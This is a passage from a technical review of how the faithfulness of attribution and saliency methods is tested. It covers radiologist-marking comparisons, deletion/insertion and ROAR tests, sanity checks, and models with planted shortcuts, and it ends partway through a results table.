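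The highlighted hospital mark could also be a suppressor. If one hospital's machine produces darker X-rays, a good network could use the mark to recognise the machine and correct for the darkness. A faithful map of this network would highlight the mark, just as it would for a network that used the mark as a shortcut.

### Comparing attributions with human markings

Researchers often test an attribution method by asking people to mark the relevant part of an image and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan and colleagues expect the object to matter most in the majority of images, but point out that its surroundings can contribute too. When they applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method also highlighted pixels on a leaf. If the network used the leaf to recognise the butterfly, the attribution was right, but a test based on a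 box around the butterfly would count it as partly wrong.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and these outlines became the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people could match it. The researchers tested the attribution methods only on cases where the network had correctly detected the finding.

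All seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but on average its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. Its *hit rate*, the share of maps whose brightest point fell inside the reference outline, was 29% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's was 76% lower. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'.

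The two measures can also disagree. One map of fluid around the lungs overlapped with the reference by only 7.8% but counted as a hit. A radiologist's outline of an enlarged area in the middle of the chest overlapped by 68.2%, but the point the radiologist chose was a miss.

The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, are the most puzzling. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969. Yet the overlap between Grad-CAM's maps and the devices averaged only 16.3%, and the hit rate was 35.7%. Every cell of the table of four cases offers a possible explanation:

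- **Sound model, faithful method.** The network uses legitimate evidence outside the outline, or a suppressor.
- **Sound model, unfaithful method.** The network looks at the device, but the map puts the evidence somewhere else.
- **Unsound model, faithful method.** The network infers the device from something else, such as signs that the patient was lying in bed.
- **Unsound model, unfaithful method.** The network uses a shortcut, and the map highlights a different irrelevant area.

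Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the method caused the poor results. Their study is still a good reason not to use these maps to find a lesion, but it can't show how faithfully the maps describe the network.

High overlap is also ambiguous, partly because some findings always appear in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned saliency maps into boxes and compared each one with control boxes of the same size in other positions. A box passed if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box. For an enlarged heart, a control box in a fixed position passed every time, so a perfect result on that finding can't be used to judge the map. On the other seven findings, Grad-CAM reliably beat the controls for only three, or four with a different measure of overlap. Radiologists beat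 similar controls on four to seven findings in another set of X-rays, so beating the controls is possible.

Qiu also shows that a map can get better at finding disease while getting worse at explaining the model. The paper's new method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's map by a second map of unusual-looking areas, which comes from a separate network trained without diagnoses. A box drawn from a map passed if its overlap with the radiologist's box was at least a tenth of the total area the two covered. PACE's boxes passed 63.6% of the time and Grad-CAM's 56.9%, though part of this lead came from PACE drawing smaller boxes. Qiu then covered patches of the X-rays to see which ones affected the classifier's score. PACE matched those effects least well of the three methods compared. This makes sense, because one of its two maps comes from a network that has no influence on the classifier's diagnosis.

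In some datasets, a model may be able to predict a diagnosis without using the diseased part of the image. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside it. A classifier trained on these scans might use both the tumour and the rest of the image, and an attribution map that covered only the tumour would then look perfect but leave out some of what the classifier used.

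Agreement with human markings is therefore evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, as Zhou and colleagues put it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, separates the two. It measures the overlap between heatmaps and the areas radiologists mark, but lists the result under plausibility. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) counts a heatmap as faithful only if it overlaps with the radiologist's markings more than control boxes do and if covering its brightest patches affects the model's answer. Every medical vision-language model in that study failed at least one of its tests, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. Requiring overlap seems too strict for a test of faithfulness, though, because a heatmap that correctly showed a model relying on a shortcut would fail.

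### Looking in the right place and getting the wrong answer

A doctor may care more about whether the diagnosis on the screen is wrong than about shortcuts in general. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps help detect such errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network predicted, they measured how strongly the Grad-CAM heatmap was concentrated on the chest. They then compared how well this measure and the network's confidence separated correct predictions from false ones.

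These are the AUCs for one of the networks, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map was useless at the first two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi, where 56.6% of the findings the network reported were false. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence made it worse in Hanoi, because the researchers had tuned the detector at NIH, where more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors.

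The measure was crude because it counted any part of the chest as a plausible place to look, and another way of summarising the maps might do better. Some of the apparent errors at NIH were probably mistakes in the labels, which a program had extracted from written reports. But Chapagai and colleagues have a good explanation for the result. When a network confidently predicts a disease that isn't there, it is usually responding to something in the chest that resembles the disease. The map can therefore be faithful and highlight a place where any radiologist would look, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

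## Testing an attribution by removing features

One way to test faithfulness without human markings is to remove the features an attribution ranks highest and run the model again. If the model relied on them, its score should change. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue that this is fairer than comparing an attribution map with a human-drawn box, because the network may have relied on something outside the box.

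### How the tests work

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests for images. The *deletion* test removes pixels from most to least important and records the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The *insertion* test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so the area is large.

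Let N be all the features, Tₖ the k features with the highest attributions, and s(S) the score when only the features in the group S are present. Then, approximately,

deletion = average over k of s(N without Tₖ)

insertion = average over k of s(Tₖ)

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two similar measures for text. They remove or keep a single group of top-ranked words, T, and compare the result with the original score:

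comprehensiveness = s(N) − s(N without T)

sufficiency = s(N) − s(T)

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the important words should lower the score. For sufficiency, despite its name, a low value is good, because the important words alone should support the score almost as well as the whole text does. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged each measure over several sizes of T, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. If the deletion test uses the same group sizes and removes features in the same way, average comprehensiveness equals the original score minus the deletion area. Likewise, average sufficiency equals the original score minus the insertion area.

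Removing any words may change the score, so the results need to be compared with those from removing random words. On movie reviews, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.187 on average, while removing random words lowered it by 0.058. On articles about clinical trials, the figures were 0.006 and −0.001, so LIME was barely better than chance.

These four measures use only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one that also uses the sizes of the attributions. It subtracts some amount I from the input, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

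infidelity = average over I of [ Σ bᵢIᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)) ]²

Here bᵢ is feature i's attribution per unit of change. In the first version of the risk score, the weights of 1 for priors and −0.1 for age have zero infidelity, because a linear model's weights predict the effect of any change exactly.

For other models, the result depends on which changes the tester chooses. If we remove one symptom at a time from the AND model's patient with both symptoms, the score falls by 1 each time. Attributions of 1 and 1 predict this perfectly, while the Shapley values of ½ and ½ have an infidelity of ¼. If we always remove both symptoms together, the score also falls by 1, but the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and attributions of 1 and 1 have an infidelity of 1. Attributions of 1 for fever and 0 for the rash would also have an infidelity of 0 in this test.

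Yeh and colleagues proved general versions of this. A test that makes tiny changes to one feature at a time favours the gradient, and a test that resets one feature to its baseline favours single removal. A test that resets random groups of features, with KernelSHAP's weights, favours Shapley values. A method can therefore score best simply because it defines "contribution" the same way the test does.

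### When the tests disagree

Suppose a patient has three findings, A, B and C. The model's score is 1 with all three, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, 0.8 with B and C, and 0.6 with A and C. One explanation names A as the most important finding, and another names B.

| Explanation | Score with only this finding | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this finding | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
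|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A scores higher on sufficiency because it is stronger evidence on its own, while B scores higher on comprehensiveness because it adds more when the other findings are present. Likewise, the order A, B, C does better on insertion and the order B, A, C does better on deletion. This holds whatever the scores for the remaining combinations, because the curves for the two orders differ only at the point where one finding has been added or removed.

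Shanklin and colleagues proved in November 2026 that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. They compare three attributions for this model. They test infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and test sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two top-ranked features.

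| Attributions for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions does best on one measure. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially odd.

The proof shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are. Some appear in the results of DeYoung and colleagues, who ranked words by gradient and by attention, the weights a network uses internally to combine words. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency on five, by no more than 0.015. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a similar pattern in images, where sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

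Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever chooses one of these measures should justify it from the setting, including the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose, as they tried to do for credit notices. They don't think any single measure is the correct one. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which.

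In the example with three findings, a doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up the sample for B wants to know what the score would be without B, which is a reason to use comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is more useful to a doctor who has only the result for A and is deciding whether to order the other tests. A supplier should justify its choice of test before seeing the results, because otherwise it could run every test and report the one its explanations pass.

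### Inputs the model has never seen

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs. As with the black square over the hospital's mark, the score may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. By this measure, lost information explains only about 13 points of the 76-point fall, and the rest came from the original network's inability to use the information that remained.

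Altering an image can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the insertion test reveals an oval patch on a plain background, the network may confidently classify the image as a balloon. They start the insertion test from a blurred image to make this less likely. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings.

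*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts far from it. That is a good reason to trust the early part of a deletion curve, but it doesn't apply to the end of the curve, where the image is blank too.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to the usual complaint. They say that for one fixed model, the cause of the fall is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the model responded. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and its response to a strange input may reflect something else.

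One example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, we replace it with a neutral placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training on this task, so the model's score for it depends largely on chance factors such as the model's random starting weights. Suppose the word "terrible" scores 0.95 for "negative". If the placeholder scores 0.5, the word's importance is the difference, 0.45. If another training run gives the placeholder 0.9, the importance is only 0.05, although both models learned the same thing about "terrible".

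Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training the model on texts with most of their words removed, so that it learns to handle them. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The loss seems small, but only the developer can train the model this way, so the method isn't available to a hospital or court that wants to test a finished model.

### When either of two features is enough

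Removal tests can give misleading results for redundant features, even when the altered inputs are ordinary. If either fever or a rash is enough for the diagnosis, as in the OR model, removing one from a patient who has both doesn't change the prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that whichever feature the test removes first will then appear useless.

An explanation that names only fever would have a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible score for this model, and a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect. For the AND model, the same explanation would score 1 on both measures, which is perfect for comprehensiveness and the worst possible score for sufficiency.

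Removing more features helps with redundancy, because the score has to fall once both symptoms are gone. But it also makes the inputs stranger. An image may contain the same information in thousands of pixels, and removing every copy leaves little of the image.

### Retraining the model after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to deal with strange inputs, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

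1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution. Because this network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity should no longer explain a drop in accuracy. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each version and each share of pixels removed.

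Some popular methods did badly. Removing the pixels that gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels, on all three collections and for every share removed. SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either. Two variants of SmoothGrad easily beat random removal: one squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

Those results don't necessarily mean that gradients are less faithful than random numbers. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole missing object, such as a bird, in the same way.

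In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this explanation on photographs of birds. They removed half of each image, either as random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71% without the scattered pixels and 28% without the rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model, yet the rectangle would score far better as an attribution under ROAR.

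They then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR performance to the level of Grad-CAM's.

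Retraining can also penalise a good attribution. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it. But the retrained network can still classify the image correctly from the position of the hole, so the attribution scores poorly.

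Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding ones, which makes the shape of the removed region hard to detect. ROAD also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%, and its rankings of attribution methods depend less on whether the test starts with the most or the least important pixels. Blurry maps still have an advantage under ROAD. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

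The most basic objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is not the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very probably used the missing features. They are less sure what to conclude when accuracy doesn't fall, since the same information may be available elsewhere in the image. In the simplest case, given by Zhou and colleagues, a model relies only on x₁, and a model retrained without x₁ does just as well using x₂. ROAR would then reject an attribution that correctly gave all the credit to x₁.

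A false attribution can also score better on ROAR than a true one. Suppose the label always equals x₁, but a badly trained model relies on x₂, which is pure noise. A faithful attribution identifies x₂. After x₂ is removed, a new model can still predict every label from x₁, so the attribution gets the worst possible score. A rule that always selects x₁, without using any information about the model, gets the best possible score. Song and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that ROAR can reward uninformative maps.

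Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR has a similar problem. They created data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and tested a ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the four informative features.

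They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer. But in their formula, the 12 features carried noise that also contaminated the other four. The original model would have used the 12 to cancel that noise, like the second sensor in the heartbeat example. It therefore did rely on them, and the test without retraining was arguably right about the model. Retraining showed which features a model needs to predict the label, which is a fact about the data.

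Retraining also can't assess a single explanation because, as Hase and colleagues note, ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations at once. A patient who wants to know whether the attribution map for their own scan is faithful would learn only how the method performs on average, for a retrained model that the hospital doesn't use.

### Seven methods on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study from September 2026, shows how much these choices matter for a medical model. The researchers used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labeled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They trained a transformer, a network that divides each image into patches, on 792 of the scans. They then compared seven attribution methods on 116 others by removing or restoring patches in steps of 5%.

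They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: an extremely dark one, an extremely bright one, or the lowest value in that scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, makes the network skip the patch altogether, which is possible with a transformer. These are the areas under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better:

| Ranking of patches | Dark | Lowest value | Bright | Attention masking |
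|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention weights from every layer, came first with dark patches. Grad-CAM came first with bright patches and with the lowest value, and the two tied under attention masking. Grad-CAM did better on insertion, while Gradient Attention Rollout did better on deletion when the researchers counted only the first 30% of the patches. These differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't clearly show which method is better.

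The comparison with random removal is more informative. With dark patches, Grad-CAM beat random removal by only 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random removal by 0.176 and HiResCAM by 0.095. The dark patches probably disturbed the network so much that their location hardly mattered. Someone who ran only the dark-patch test could conclude that all the methods were useless.

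The results also depended on whether a map explained one particular diagnosis. Grad-CAM normally shows the evidence for a single class, such as malignant, whereas some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its deletion area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random removal. Part of its lead over the attention-based methods therefore came from explaining a specific diagnosis.

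The researchers recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing methods that explain one class separately from methods that don't, and testing saliency maps numerically before interpreting them clinically. Their results come from one dataset and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Attention masking may not be a complete solution, since a scan with missing patches may also be unlike the whole scans a network was trained on.

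## Testing methods on models whose reliance is known

The breast-scan study could rank its seven methods in several ways, but nobody could tell which ranking was right because nobody knew which patches the network had used. Other researchers avoid this problem by building or altering a model so that they know in advance which features it relies on, then checking whether an attribution method identifies them. If the method identifies different features, the error lies in the method rather than in the model or the reader's expectations.

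### Scrambling what the model has learned

The easiest test model to set up is one that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked how its saliency maps changed. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains why the trained network classified an image as a bird should change a great deal when the weights are replaced.

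They randomised the weights cumulatively, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. For a large photograph classifier this took 17 steps, and they compared the map at each step with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for over 95% of them. It could only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than chance. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

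Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in these tests. Maps from Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, barely changed when the weights were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backprop map. When the labels were random, Guided Backprop's maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in a way a reader could easily accept.

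With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps, but the signs of the attributions were soon scrambled. A tiny linear model shows why. Suppose its input is an image of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| | Weights | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2, −1, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 3, −2 |
| Random model | −1, 4, −2, 1 | 0, 0, −2, 1 |

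Both maps are blank on the left and active on the right because the image looks that way. Only the signs show that the model has changed, and many saliency maps omit them.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The researchers suggest this is because the gradient at a pixel in a convolutional network depends on which nearby units are active. In a patch of plain sky the same units are active everywhere, but the pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge can show up even if the weights are random.

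### A reply about the choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images may have caused this result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to. The trained network should respond to the digit too. The two maps could then be similar and both correct, and the test would wrongly fail the method.

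They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. Its maps for the trained networks differed from those for random ones and highlighted the relevant object, as the plain gradient's maps did.

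Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. It doesn't help someone who has a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph of a bird, because that map may still look the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they worry that the test is too weak to choose between methods, because so many can pass it. Even a method that used the weights to generate random dots would pass, because its picture would change whenever the weights did.

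### Planting a feature the model has to use

A stronger test specifies where the attribution should go. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Each network's accuracy fell to about 10%, or chance level, when they removed what it was trained to name, and rose slightly when they removed the rest of the image. An attribution method should therefore assign more importance to a dog when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network.

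This gives only a relative answer. Yang and Kim also varied how many kinds of scene contained a dog, so that the dog was sometimes a clue to the scene. Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network doesn't need this clue, because the background already identifies the scene perfectly. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog did lower accuracy on them from 97% to 78%. The network was therefore using the dog to some extent, but nobody can say how much of the attribution should have gone to it.

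Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which a model can do well only by using a known feature. They took photographs of two similar species of bird and randomly gave each photograph one of two new labels, with equal probability. Nothing in the photographs then predicted the labels, so no model could expect to be right more than half the time on new ones. Next, they altered only the photographs with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model that labels 95% of new photographs correctly must be using the alteration, because the probability of doing that well by luck on 200 test photographs is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

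Their measure is the share of the attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the region R where the alteration can appear:

share = Σ |aᵢ| over the pixels in R / Σ |aᵢ| over all the pixels

For an accurate model this should be close to 100%, however small R is. R has to cover every place where either label could have a mark, since a model can also use the absence of a mark. If one label has a watermark along the top edge and the other has it along the bottom, a model could use only the top edge and predict the second label when the watermark is missing there.

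Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, each on a random pair of species with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They then applied five attribution methods to the 70 models that were more than 95% accurate. No method reliably placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the image would have scored 40%, so SHAP's maps did contain information. But they still put almost a third of their attribution on pixels that had almost nothing to do with the model's success.

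The methods often detected a model's reliance on a watermark better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. LIME can cover a watermark and measure how the score changes, but it is very unlikely to create one by hiding parts of a photograph. This matters in medicine because a model may call a patient healthy when the cancer centre's timestamp is absent, and the map for that patient might show nothing unusual in the corner where the timestamp would be.

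The researchers also followed the models during training. As a model becomes more accurate, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more attribution, which makes it less useful for finding faint artefacts, the ones people are most likely to have missed.

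In another experiment they kept some of the original information. Suppose each photograph keeps its true label with probability r, and the alteration still reveals the new label perfectly. The bird alone then allows an accuracy of at most r. If we treat the bird and the alteration as two features, and accuracy as the score to divide between them, the alteration's Shapley value is

½ × [ (1 − 0.5) + (1 − r) ]

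when the model gets everything it can from the bird. The first bracket is what the alteration adds to guessing, and the second is what it adds to the bird. The total to divide is 0.5, so the alteration's share is 1.5 − r, or more if the model uses the bird less well. At r = 0.8 it should get at least 70%. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend, even though SHAP is designed to estimate Shapley values. This comparison is looser than the main one, because the formula divides a model's accuracy and a SHAP map divides a single score.

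### Attention to the wrong words

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using those words. Yet the words, which made up 7.9% of the text, received only 8.6% of the network's attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

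This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as attributions, at least in this kind of network. One likely reason is that the network combines information from neighbouring words before it computes attention, so the weight on "beer" may partly reflect the word "the" in front of it.

They had more success with *rationale models*, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These usually selected the right articles. But when the researchers made the articles informative in only one half of each review, the models often selected some from the other half as well, which would have led a reader to conclude that those articles mattered too.

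### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, a developer checking a model for shortcuts usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of the training images.

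To check whether a network had learned a shortcut such as the tag, they added the tag to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often it switched to the class with the tag. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they counted the network as relying on the tag. A *normal* network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every shortcut they tested.

They then compared the maps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They scored the match with a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. A good method should score high for the networks that rely on the tag and low for the normal ones.

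| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they also highlighted it when the network ignored it, and for dogs the gradient did so slightly more. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little basis for deciding whether the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even in networks that depended on it.

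A developer who has never heard of the tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and normal networks on such images. For hands, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone. The low figures don't obviously support this, because the maps did differ. But two normal networks may also produce different maps, and a developer with one network has no second set of maps for comparison.

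They also showed 200 people a dog classifier and asked how likely they would be to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

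### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues give a more favourable answer in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They point out that similarity scores are hard to interpret, and replace the human reader with a second model. This model predicts from one attribution map whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut. If its predictions are right only half the time, it has found no useful information in the maps.

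For each shortcut, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. They trained the second model on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. With integrated gradients, it correctly identified whether a network relied on the shortcut 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures, depending on the shortcut, and 99% to 100% of the time on the other. On the second set, it did nearly as well when the picture had no shortcut and came from an unaffected class, where a person would see nothing unusual in the map.

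So the maps can contain a lot of information about a network's flaws that people fail to notice, but that information is hard to use. The second model needed the maps of 140 networks whose flaws were already known, and no such collection exists for a shortcut nobody has thought of. It may also have detected something other than reliance. The two groups of networks had different training data, which could have left other traces in their maps. That might explain the second model's near-perfect results on pictures where the shortcut played no part. Cardozo and colleagues present their result as a reason to look for better ways of extracting the information.

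### Setting the weights by hand

Even a perfectly accurate network may not use every informative feature its designers put in the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test that counted all the informative objects as relevant. Similarly, if a network has learned to recognise squares, we don't know whether it uses the whole square or only the corners.

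The same doubt applies to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), in which Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues placed six kinds of shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Because every shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, their networks, which were about 99% accurate, must have used the shapes, though not necessarily all of each shape.

Zhang and colleagues removed the doubt by writing the network themselves. Its task is to say which colour covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. For each colour, three small groups of units check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values match, and each outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The network then computes

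ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

which is 1 only if all three match. Adding this up over the image gives the number of pixels of that colour. Every pixel of the colour counts equally, the background doesn't count at all, and pixels of rival colours count against it once the network turns its totals into probabilities.

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often confused those that raised the score with those that lowered it. LIME's result depended on which program had divided the image into patches. Integrated gradients and single removal passed when the baseline was the true background colour and failed when it was black, although the two colours are nearly the same. Some of this difference may not be an error in the methods, since attributions relative to different baselines measure different things. But black is a common default, and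 a user of a real network has no true background colour to look up.

The known answers also allowed Zhang and colleagues to test the removal tests. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the truth, and again by insertion, deletion and *Sensitivity-N*, which checks whether the total attribution of a group of pixels tracks the change in score when someone removes them. They did this for two versions of the network. One simply ignores unfamiliar colours. The other has extra units that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count, to imitate what a trained network might do with a strange input. These are the correlations between each test's ranking and the true one:

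| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed by unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
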